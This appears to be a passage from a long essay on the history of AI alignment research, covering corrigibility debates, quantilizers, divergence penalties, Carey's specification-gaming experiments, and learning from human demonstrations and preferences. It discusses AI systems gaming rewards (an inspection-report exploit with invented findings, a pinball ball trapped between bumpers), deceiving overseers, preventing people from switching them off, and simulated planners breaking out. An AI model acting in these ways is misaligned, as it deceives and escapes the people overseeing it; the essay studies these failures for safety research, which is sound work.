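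The user's wisdom also matters for self-correction. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, pointed out that overseers can be wrong about their own values and may have little interest in hearing arguments against them. Someone who prefers advisers who agree with them may well approve of an AI that agrees with them too, and the AI then becomes steadily better at serving their mistaken values. Dai argued that to conclude that a corrigible AI is safe, we have to assume that people who start with somewhat distorted values will tend to arrive at better ones with the AI's help. But if this is true, designs that try to learn human values directly could also recover from initial errors, and the act-based approach loses much of its advantage.

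I think Dai's argument weakens the claim that everything in the crater ends up in the same place, but not the claim about killing or deceiving the user.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the predicted genie

Yudkowsky doubted that a machine's errors about people would be this mild. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky's objection was that a machine learning to predict humans might generalize that they take, and approve of, whatever action maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). The machine would have to fill in its own version of what people value and how they reason. In some new situation, the best action according to that version might kill the users, and the machine would predict that they approve.

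Christiano was unconvinced. This prediction looks "comically bad" to a human, and he thought the main question was how much of that is because we are human ourselves. In *Corrigibility* he argued that machines can have this advantage too. Judging whether a described plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a good deception, so a machine clever enough to deceive people should be able to predict that they would object. He also expected these predictions to improve as machines got smarter.

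Yudkowsky and Christiano made their disagreement more precise by discussing a "genie", an AI that cautiously carries out people's short-term orders and describes its plans so that people can check them. Yudkowsky thought this was plausibly much easier to build safely than an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long term. Christiano proposed turning any such genie into an act-based agent. Whenever the genie would consult a person, the act-based agent does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's answer and acts as if the person had given it.

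Christiano claimed that this predicted genie will fail catastrophically only if one of its predictions is inaccurate or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. He also made the stronger claim that, if the person behaves sensibly, an inaccurate prediction will cause a catastrophe only if it is obviously and badly wrong.

Yudkowsky largely accepted the weaker claim, provided the predictions really were accurate, but he expected most genies worth building to predict less accurately than that. Against the stronger claim, he asked Christiano to imagine ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, and the AI predicts "red". The person finds the mistake absurd, but it was a reasonable inference from what the AI had seen.

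He was more worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person would give an important warning at least once in 100 rounds of instructions. In any given round, the machine can reasonably predict that the person won't give it, and will usually be right. But if it makes that prediction 100 times in a row, the warning never appears, and the result may be a disaster.

Christiano suggested a fairly simple remedy for part of this problem, which was to train a classifier to flag any instruction with even a 1 percent chance of drawing a vigorous objection from a person. This would catch a warning that is unlikely on each round. But the classifier has to distinguish a 1 percent chance from zero, and it may fail to do so if the training data contain nothing like the tenth barrel.

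Christiano thought it would be impractical to keep consulting a real person, because medium-term decisions often require advice from other AI systems, which would need human guidance of their own. If every system consults a person and ten AI advisers, three layers of advisers add 1,110 human consultations to a single decision.

Yudkowsky thought some kinds of caution would be much easier to teach than a full model of human judgement. For example, a low-impact genie might make a burrito safely without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano didn't see how to define harm or caution without predicting what the user would count as harmful. He treated an order to paint all the cars pink as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and the user's dislike of huge side effects as more evidence of the same kind.

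This dispute rested on a disagreement about the effects of prediction errors. Christiano expected machines to make many errors about people, but he thought the resulting failures wouldn't look malignant. The machine would for a while do things that people didn't quite want, as it might after an error about anything else. He feared the catastrophe of a machine intelligently pursuing an alien goal, but saw no reason why misjudging the user should produce one. Yudkowsky replied that some other optimization process might search out a case where the user mistakenly approves of something extreme. The action would then be fatal even though the machine had predicted the user's approval correctly.

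Christiano conceded one exotic risk, that a machine might make absurd predictions because it had come to believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the user. He set the problem aside without solving it.

He also hoped they could agree that how hard these things were to learn was an empirical question. Yudkowsky mainly worried that nobody would be able to test it in time. A simple system might learn the right concept perfectly because its test problems were just like its training problems, and this would reveal little about a much more capable system.

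*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later critique, illustrates the same worry with a cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The post argues that AI developers have no comparable theory of how their systems will change as they grow more capable, so they will fix the visible flaws and then run out of evidence. An AI that wants to help can't fully make up for this, because it also has to guess how it will behave in conditions it has never faced.

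The post concludes that the iterative path is almost certain to fail. It reaches that estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every available test and judging how likely they are, a method it acknowledges is hard to apply without bias. Its argument about missing evidence is stronger than the estimate and applies to the same gap that Christiano had left for adversarial training.

### A planner inside the predictor

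Taylor summarized another objection in notes on a conversation in 2016, which IssaRice quotes. Humans use consequentialist reasoning, meaning they choose actions for their expected results, so a machine that predicts humans well must contain something similar, perhaps because it models the person as a roughly rational planner. If it simulates planners in enough detail, they might try to break out of the system.

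In the discussion that followed, Taylor explained why prediction might require planning. To predict someone's answer to a complex math question, a machine may have to break the problem into parts and solve each one. That would require deciding which thoughts are worth having, as the person does. Simple pattern recognition might be enough to predict a minute of human thought, but probably not two weeks of research.

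The danger is a machine that is good at planning but only mediocre at working out people's goals. It might predict human plans well throughout training, then occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong objective. In Taylor's view, a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a partly accurate one might not be. This is almost the reverse of the crater argument, in which a rough model was enough. Taylor was presenting the case as strongly as possible and wasn't completely convinced by it.

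Another participant objected that a machine can learn to predict the weather without built-in weather faculties, so it should be able to learn to predict planners without its designers understanding planning. Taylor agreed that a machine could learn planning this way. She said the more controversial claim was that designers need to understand planning to train *safe* predictors of people who plan.

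Christiano conceded a good deal here. He thought the argument was mostly right that hard prediction problems need some consequentialism, and that a predictor produced by brute-force search may contain it in a form nobody understands. So a design that "just" needs a good predictor of humans hasn't necessarily made the problem any easier. (Most of the extinction arguments that Cohen and Hutter later disputed involve some such subroutine inside the imitator.)

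Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about what researchers should do about it. MIRI wanted to understand the theory of good reasoning first. This included decision theory, which studies how an agent should turn beliefs and goals into choices. An agent that starts with a bad decision theory may see no reason to change it. Christiano replied that an act-based agent can start with the wrong decision theory and still end up with the right one, because it defers to humans, who can change the theory. He called this a central advantage of the approach and thought nobody had given a strong response.

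The best response he could think of was that a bad theory might do damage before anyone corrected it, for example if a distant superintelligence tried to blackmail the agent. He took this somewhat seriously, but thought humans might handle such surprises about as badly as an act-based AI would.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to work on first. Christiano wanted to start by solving alignment for existing techniques, because researchers could study them concretely and because they would matter most if advanced AI arrived soon. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that future techniques would bring the biggest difficulties and that safe AI probably couldn't be built with current ones.

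### Whether maximizing approval is still maximizing

One objection to approval-directed agents, which doesn't apply to imitation in the same way, is that they still maximize a score. Christiano's remedy was to apply approval inside the agent as well, but a critic quoted by IssaRice doubted that this would stop the agent from maximizing. The critic argued that until someone writes down the mathematics that will replace maximization, it isn't clear that the agent would avoid the same problems.

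IssaRice lists several other replies that Christiano seemed to rely on. Obviously catastrophic actions will look bad to the overseer. The overseer is also supposed to be much smarter than the agent being trained, which makes subtler problems easier to detect. Finally, the agent compares individual actions, so it can't carry out a long scheme to deceive the overseer unless each step earns high approval on its own.

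The protection this last point gives depends on the size of an action. The overseer has many chances to object if each action is a single sentence in an email. But if an action is "run the company for a year", one approval covers thousands of decisions, and the agent can still search over entire schemes. IssaRice notes that Christiano sometimes treated something as large as "help me stay in control" as one action.

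A rough model can also do more harm when the agent searches through more actions. Suppose one in a million available actions is disastrous, but the agent's flawed model of the user gives it a top rating. An agent that considers ten actions has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming across such an action. With the same model, an agent that considers ten million will almost certainly find at least one, and may well choose it.

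In response to Christiano's original argument, Ryan Carey made the general point that actions close to good human behavior may well be good too, if the agent draws them from something like the range of things people actually do. But if the agent optimizes over all possible actions, it may find extreme ones that its designers never considered, and the fact that small departures from good behavior are harmless no longer offers much protection.

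## 2015–2016: Quantilizers and penalties for straying from human behaviour

Carey's reply to Christiano points to a compromise in which designers let the machine search but limit how far its choices depart from human ones. Taylor defined an exact rule of this kind, the quantilizer, in a post that LessWrong's *Quantilization* page dates to September 28, 2015, nine days after Christiano's post on meeting halfway.

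### Choosing at random from the best few

An older way to make a machine try less hard is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that passes a threshold. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes how this can fail. Suppose a machine has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, and this plan passes because the threshold sets only a minimum.

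A quantilizer works differently:

1. Start from a base distribution, which gives a probability to each available action.
2. Sort the actions by score, best first.
3. Go down the list, keeping actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. (If the last action would overshoot, keep only part of its probability.)
4. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities kept.

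If q is 0.01, the machine can approximate this by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution and picking at random from the ten that score best. If q is 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the best-scoring action that the base distribution can produce.

Taylor presented the design at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her workshop paper, suggests that the base distribution could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The result is a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Suppose a system with the goal of reducing cancer rates finds that it can do so by giving people some other fatal illness. A maximizer might adopt this plan if the designers forgot to rule it out. A human doctor would almost never do it, so a quantilizer based on human actions would be unlikely to do it either.

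Taylor scored actions by expected utility, so a quantilizer doesn't have to involve approval. But designers could instead score each action by a person's predicted rating of it. The quantilizer would then choose actions that are both plausible for a human and highly rated. Neither the meeting-halfway game nor the definition of an act-based agent requires both.

### The bound on hidden costs

Write Q(a) for the probability that the base distribution gives to an action a, and P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to it. The quantilizer drops most of the actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so that they again add up to 1. For every action, therefore,

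P(a) ≤ Q(a) / q

A 0.01-quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is in the human behaviour it imitates. If a person would take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer will take it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the disastrous action gets the highest score, whereas a maximizer would then take it every time.

The same reasoning applies to average costs. Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or greater, that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

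Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(a) c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so at most 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are, but it's only reassuring if the base distribution's expected cost is very low.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best rule that keeps the expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function. Suppose a rule P makes some action a* more than 1/q times likelier than the base distribution Q does. If a* has a hidden cost of 1/Q(a*) and every other action has none, the expected cost is 1 under Q and P(a*)/Q(a*) under P, which is more than 1/q, so P breaks the guarantee.

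The designer's requirement therefore amounts to a cap of Q(a)/q on the probability of each action a. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under these caps by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the hidden cost, with only two restrictions: it can't be negative, and it must be low on average for actions drawn from the base distribution. This is pessimistic, since real errors in a score usually have some pattern, and a designer who knew the pattern could do better.

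In January 2016 Taylor gave a second justification, based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for the measure. She assumed that the score is wrong by at most k on average for actions drawn from the base distribution. The average true value of a quantilizer's choice is then at least its expected score minus k/q. If this lower bound is below zero, the machine should do nothing.

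### One formula for imitation and scoring

In April 2016 Taylor put imitation and maximization into a single formula. Writing as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, she considered an agent that chooses its distribution P over actions to maximize

E[s] − γ D_α(P‖Q)

Here E[s] is the expected score under P, Q is the base distribution, and γ is a positive number that sets how heavily the agent pays for departing from Q. D_α is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution departs from another:

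D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ P(x) (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), so it depends only on the action whose probability P raises by the largest factor relative to Q. Taylor credited a colleague named Patrick, presumably Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI, with the idea of using a model of human actions as Q. With that choice, the agent tries to score well in a somewhat human-like way.

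When α is 1, the best distribution is

P(x) ∝ Q(x) exp(s(x)/γ)

To see why, call this distribution P₁ and let Z be the sum of Q(x) exp(s(x)/γ) over all actions, so that P₁(x) = Q(x) exp(s(x)/γ)/Z. Substituting this into the objective gives γ ln Z − γ KL(P‖P₁). The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is zero when P equals P₁ and negative otherwise, so the agent does best by choosing P₁. Each action's probability under P₁ is its human probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

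When α is infinite, the solution is a quantilizer. Let 1/q be the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) at the optimum. The penalty depends only on this ratio, so the agent should choose the distribution with the highest expected score among those whose ratio never exceeds 1/q. By the argument about caps, that distribution is a q-quantilizer. γ, Q and the scores determine q, so the designer doesn't set it directly.

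Values of α between 1 and infinity give intermediate rules. Below 1 the penalty gets weaker, and orthonormal, a commenter on the post, pointed out that at zero it hardly constrains the agent. The agent can put almost all its probability on the best-scoring action, as long as it spreads the tiny remainder over everything else a human might do.

### An example with three actions

Suppose a program writes inspection reports and scores each one by the rating it expects from a supervisor. Of a human inspector's reports, 90 percent are routine and score 1, and 9 percent are unusually careful and score 2. The remaining 1 percent impress the supervisor with invented findings, an exploit that scores 10.

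With γ = 1, the formula for α = 1 gives the three reports weights of 0.90 × e¹, 0.09 × e² and 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 2.4, 0.7 and 220. The exploit gets about 98.6 percent of the probability. With γ = 5, the weights are about 1.10, 0.13 and 0.07, and the exploit gets 5.7 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the exploit and the careful report and multiplies their probabilities by 10.

| Rule | Routine report | Careful report | Exploit | Expected score |
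|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the human | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.18 |
| KL penalty, γ = 5 | 84.1% | 10.3% | 5.7% | 1.61 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.80 |
| KL penalty, γ = 1 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 98.6% | 9.88 |
| Maximizing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

With γ = 5, the KL penalty produces the exploit less often than the quantilizer does, but this depends on the exploit's score. If the exploit scored 100, the same penalty would produce it more than 99.9999 percent of the time, while the quantilizer would still produce it 10 percent of the time. The quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so raising the exploit's score when it is already the highest doesn't make the exploit more likely.

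With a KL penalty, a fixed rating scale also limits how much more likely an action can become than it was for the human. If scores run from 1 to 10, the limit is a factor of exp(9/γ). With γ = 5 this is about 6, which is a useful guarantee. With γ = 1 it is about 8,100, which is too large to protect against something that people do once in a hundred decisions.

I set q = 0.1 by hand in the table because no value of γ would produce it in this example. With α infinite, the program always chooses the exploit if γ is below about 1.9 and just copies the human if γ is higher. A designer who wants the quantilizer's guarantee would do better to fix q than to try to get a reasonable q by adjusting γ.

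In the table's example, if the quantilizer also discarded the top-scoring 1 percent, only careful reports would be left. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a LessWrong discussion, explains that cutting off the top can be the best policy if the score becomes unreliable fast enough as actions get further from the well-understood region. The standard quantilizer assumes no such pattern. Under its assumptions, the hidden cost is just as likely to be in the careful report as in the exploit, so dropping the exploit would only lower the score.

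Taylor's post also describes an approximate way to train such an agent. The agent draws sample actions from P, averages their scores, and subtracts a penalty estimated from the ratios P(x)/Q(x) of the same samples. This requires models that can efficiently calculate the probability of a particular action. Taylor suggested variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and learn to generate more like it. Language models also calculate a probability for each piece of text they produce. Their developers later adopted the penalty with α = 1.

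### When the machine can't do it the human way

Taylor ended the post with a problem for her formula. Suppose a human and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way the human does. The AI first trains a model Q to imitate the human filling in a puzzle. Because the AI can't follow the human's method, Q imitates the human poorly and usually gets the puzzle wrong.

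Suppose Q solves one puzzle in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will solve at most one in 10,000. To solve puzzles reliably, it would need a q of about one in a million, which could also make any other action a million times more likely.

The KL penalty has a similar problem. If a solved puzzle scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, a γ of 0.05 is low enough for the machine to solve the puzzle 99.8 percent of the time. But it does this by making correct solutions about a million times more likely than they were under Q, which leaves little to keep its method human-like.

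Staying close to human behaviour is little use to a machine that can succeed only by a different method, as in the block-stacking problem. Taylor thought that something like meeting halfway might be necessary. If the human switched to a method that the machine could also follow, Q would contain more correct solutions, and a mild penalty or a moderate q would be enough to select them.

A discussion of Taylor's first post also suggested using the game to train a quantilizer, with a second system betting on whether each action came from the machine or from the base distribution. The odds can be set so that betting on the machine is worthwhile only when it is more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to have taken the action. The machine can then avoid losing by staying within the quantilizer's cap. As with Eva, this protects only against differences that the second system can learn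 to detect.

### Small departures that add up

The bound applies to a single decision, and the protection it gives can disappear over a series of them. Suppose a machine makes ten decisions in a row as a quantilizer with q = 0.5. It is at most twice as likely as a human to take any given action, but it can be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to take a particular sequence of ten. If a person would take some disastrous sequence of actions once in a million attempts, the machine might do so about once in a thousand.

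This is harmless if the hidden costs of the separate decisions simply add up, because the total expected cost is then still at most 1/q times the human's. But Taylor gave an extreme example of why this assumption is risky. A trading program buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the recorded file as a program. A trader that followed the right pattern could write a dangerous AI into the file, even though none of its trades would be more than twice as likely as under the coin flip. Taylor noted that a program quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't do this, so the example shows only that limits on each step don't by themselves rule it out.

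Quantilizing over whole plans restores the original bound, but good plans have to be reasonably common in the base distribution. If a person facing ten decisions takes the better of two options half the time, only one plan in 1,024 gets all ten right. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 will rarely choose that plan. With q = 0.001, it will choose it nearly every time, but the guarantee is much weaker.

Later work made the calculations for long sequences easier. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty on the reward at each step, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Quantilizing in this setting is therefore not fundamentally harder than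 ordinary optimization. However, the method generalizes the case where the costs of separate decisions are independent, so it doesn't address dangers like the trading program's, where only the pattern of decisions causes harm.

### Finding a base distribution worth trusting

Taylor and colleagues thought the main problem with quantilizers was finding a suitable base distribution. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its best 1 percent has to be good enough to do the task. Ordinary human behavior probably meets both conditions for writing an email. But even the best 1 percent of what researchers might do may not be enough to cure a disease that no human researcher has been able to cure.

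A very good model of a human creates a different problem. It may predict a particular person's action in a particular situation with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. If the model gives one reply to an email a probability of 99.99 percent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will send that reply at least 99 percent of the time. A weaker model would spread its probability more widely, but some of that spread would come from the model's errors rather than from real variation in what the person might do.

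One possible remedy is to vary the person's circumstances slightly. The model could predict what they would choose if the options were in a different order, or if a few random words had just come to mind. This would bring in plans that the person passed over only because they didn't think of them. But it can go wrong if the variation affects which choice is best, such as changing the room's temperature when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

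Even ordinary human actions may be a bad starting point for a machine with much better foresight. Small choices can have large effects that no person could predict, some very good and some very bad. When a human is choosing, the good and bad effects roughly cancel out. A quantilizer that selects for a narrow goal might keep most of the bad effects and lose the good ones. MIRI listed this among the known weaknesses of the design, along with its behavior in repeated decisions.

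*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that designers have no obvious way to estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. As they adjust the setting, performance seems to improve until the system fails, possibly all at once. The inspection reports show how this could happen. Suppose a report with invented findings is really worth −5, while the other two are worth what they score.

| q | Expected score | Expected true value |
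|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.80 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −5 |

Someone who saw only the scores would keep lowering q. The best q depends on the exploit's true value, which the designer doesn't know. In this example, q = 0.1 is best if that value is between −8 and 2. Below −8, the program should copy the human, and above 2, it should always choose the exploit.

There is also some disagreement about whether a quantilizer would stay a quantilizer. A satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do its job, since this is a very effective way to pass a threshold. MIRI argued that a quantilizer can avoid this because it would be bizarre for a human to hand decisions to a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds other agents. I think MIRI's argument works only if the base distribution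 makes such delegation rare. Software engineers often write optimization programs, so a quantilizer that imitates them might well write one too.

### MIRI's 2016 agenda

Quantilizers became part of a broader research program. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team (Taylor, LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time for at least a year on alignment for systems resembling the machine learning of the time. MIRI thanked Yudkowsky and Christiano for many of the initial ideas. In August, MIRI (2016) said that Taylor was leading the program and that the institute would divide its time between this work and an older agenda on the theory of reasoning and decision-making.

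The new agenda treated human imitation and mild optimization as separate topics among its eight. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which introduced the full agenda that July, grouped human imitation with topics related to act-based agents, which are made safer by giving them less autonomy. It grouped mild optimization with topics meant for systems that pursue goals without close supervision. A quantilizer over human actions belongs under both topics.

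Taylor and colleagues asked for a measurable objective on which a better imitation of a human always gets a better score. Natural measures of likeness can fail this test, as in the example of the slow block-stacking robot. They considered having a system do what a trusted human would have done with some time to think, but warned that this could go wrong if the system performed brain surgery on the human to find out what that was. They also proposed a simpler version of the problem, in which a system sees many questions with one person's answers and has to answer new questions as that person would. They wanted a training method with some statistical guarantee that the answers would eventually be reliably good.

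Neither adversarial training nor variational autoencoders were clearly adequate for imitating people. Adversarial training is only as good as its discriminator. Taylor asked in a talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), whether the discriminator has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so by how much, and referred listeners to Christiano's posts on act-based agents and meeting halfway. Variational autoencoders, which she had suggested for the Rényi objective, can imitate people efficiently only by using "reversible" algorithms. The agenda called this a fairly strict limitation. MIRI's announcement said that strict human imitation probably couldn't be implemented efficiently.

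Taylor's talk explained mild optimization with a robot that makes sandwiches. If the robot simply made one, it might have a 99.9 percent chance of success, the remaining risk being that someone switches it off. It might raise its chances to 99.9999 percent by preventing people from interfering. A mild optimizer would stop looking once it had found the first plan. The agenda called quantilizers a promising direction for building such a system but described the field as wide open. It also suggested testing ideas in video games with exploitable glitches, to see which methods get a high score without using them.

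The team broke up before it could do much of this. By July 2017 Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that its research priorities had shifted somewhat. A few researchers elsewhere continued work on quantilizers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied them to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but left open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learned.

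### Carey's analysis and experiments

Carey analysed when a quantilizer is the right choice, first in a February 2019 post and then in a workshop paper, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). He split the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the machine can observe, and an implicit reward, which it can't. He assumed that the human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their implicit reward is at least −k on average. A teacher may forget to mention some kinds of mistake, but shouldn't often make them while demonstrating.

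Which method has the best worst-case guarantee then depends on what the explicit reward could be missing:

| What the explicit reward might miss | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses of any size, but only limited benefits | Quantilizing |
| Benefits of any size, but only limited losses | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Losses and benefits of any size | Imitating |

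Taylor's theorem covers the simplest version of the first row, where there are no hidden benefits. In the second row, the designer already knows the worst that can happen, so the machine can either take the highest explicit reward and accept the loss, or copy the demonstrations.

The last row is the most troubling for quantilizers. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards 90 percent of human actions, each with a hidden benefit of 1,000, and keeps the other 10 percent, each with a hidden loss of 9,000. The hidden effects average zero across the human demonstrations, but the quantilizer loses 9,000 every time. A larger hidden benefit would allow a larger loss. Only an exact copy of the human's behavior keeps the good and bad effects in balance.

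Carey thought this last case was the right model for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions could have complicated effects far into the future. He considered the first case possible for more limited tasks, provided that people put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations and that doing somewhat better than a human was enough. He thought the question needed experiments.

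He also criticized the common practice of adding an imitation bonus to the reward and then choosing the single action with the highest total, because all the hidden loss could be in that action. In the inspection example, adding the logarithm of each report's human probability to its score gives totals of about 0.9, −0.4 and 5.4, so the program chooses the exploit every time. Taylor's formula with α = 1 uses the same quantities at γ = 1, but it leaves 1.4 percent of the probability for honest reports.

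For his experiments, Carey modified three simulated tasks so that the explicit reward was misleading:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills got its reward for being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot got its reward for leaning forward. The maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score. The maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there, a trick that Carey counted as cheating.

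This was close to the kind of test MIRI's agenda had suggested. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole episodes of human play by their explicit reward and trained a network to imitate only the best fraction. He had 901 episodes for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

The quantilizers got better true results than the maximizers on all three tasks, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, while those with larger values of q were hardly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which overstates the results if imitation counts as one of them.

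The pinball result is surprising because pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey pointed out that his quantilizers learned only from samples of human play, so they could only approximate the ideal distribution. Selecting the best episodes also left the pinball quantilizer with fewer games to imitate, about 38 at q = 0.1 and about four at q = 0.01.

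## 2016–2019: From written proposals to trained systems

Researchers were starting to build parts of these proposals in this period, and Carey's quantilizers came late in it. Most of the systems from these years used either the discriminator or human ratings, but not both. In 2019, a team at OpenAI combined imitation and approval in a way that lasted. They trained a language model with a reward learned from human ratings and penalized it for departing from a model of human text.

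### How to score a machine's behavior

In 2016 Christiano described a problem that all such systems face. A learner acts, and its designers give its behavior a score between 0 and 1. They can consult an overseer who is smarter than the learner and makes good decisions, as often as they like. They need a way of scoring under which the learner's best strategy is to make good decisions too. Christiano followed the researcher Daniel Dewey in calling this the reward engineering problem, and compared three approaches:

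- In direct supervision, the overseer rates what the learner did.
- In imitation, the overseer does the task too, and the learner scores well if its behavior looks similar, for example by fooling a discriminator.
- In inverse reinforcement learning, the designers work out what reward the overseer seems to be pursuing and score the learner by that, much as Abbeel and Ng did with their simulated drivers.

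He tested direct supervision on a case of plagiarism. Suppose the learner has to draw an original picture, but copies an existing one with a few changes. The learner needs only that one picture, while the overseer might have to compare the drawing with every picture in existence to catch the copying. Even a much smarter overseer may give the copy full marks, because it has less information than the learner about how the drawing was made.

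Christiano's remedy was to show the overseer how the learner worked. This is easy if the learner looked at a painting while drawing, and much harder if it had memorized the painting during training. The learner could also explain what it did, but a useful explanation will sometimes lower its rating, so training it to explain itself well can conflict with training it to earn high ratings.

Plagiarism is an even harder problem for imitation. A discriminator has as much trouble as the overseer recognizing a copy, and the designers can't show it how the learner worked, because that would reveal which picture was the learner's. The same objection applies to Eva in the meeting-halfway game.

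Inverse reinforcement learning has a different weakness. If the overseer always builds a perfect block tower, the designers never find out whether height matters more than stability. Once learned, the reward function also acts as a rater and has a rater's blind spots. Christiano concluded that direct supervision was more promising unless someone solved this last problem. He wrote of meeting halfway that it was "not at all clear if it can work", but still listed experiments with it among the most promising research directions.

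### A discriminator without a cooperative human

Researchers did build the contest between the learner and the discriminator. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave a learner a fixed set of recorded demonstrations and let it practice in a simulator. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the simulator, which produces a list of situations and the actions it took in them.
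2. The discriminator trains to tell these pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. The learner trains by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator will attribute to the demonstrator.

In Abbeel and Ng's method, the judge could only weigh features that the designers had listed beforehand. Here the judge is a neural network, which can learn to use other differences too.

Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine simulated control tasks. On the five hardest, which involved moving bodies such as a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where random actions score 0. It matched the humanoid demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while a program that only learned to predict the demonstrator's actions never got above 60 percent. The simpler program did better on one task, reaching for a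 target with an arm.

The demonstrators were programs, not people. They had learned each task from its true reward and controlled the same simulated bodies as the learners. A learner could therefore plausibly match them, so the problem of the slow block-stacking robot never arose. Nobody took Hugh's role either, because the setting allowed no further contact with the demonstrator during training.

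### Ratings without demonstrations

Christiano was by then at OpenAI, where he worked on direct supervision. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents from human judgments alone. A person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each moment a number r and adding up the numbers for each clip:

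P(first clip preferred) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, a person would choose the first clip with a probability of 73 percent. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers this to 71 percent. Meanwhile, the agent was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward, and the next clips came from its new behavior.

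With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well across eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the score with a comparable method, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which a person would have had trouble demonstrating with the robot's body. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

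These agents were only loosely approval-directed, because they maximized total predicted reward over time, while Arthur maximizes only the rating of the next action. Their training also included nothing to keep their behavior human-like.

### Demonstrations first, ratings afterwards

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined the two kinds of human input in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agent first learned to imitate recordings of human play, then trained on a reward model that learned from comparisons of clips, as in the 2017 work. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons, so the team could run many more experiments than with human raters.

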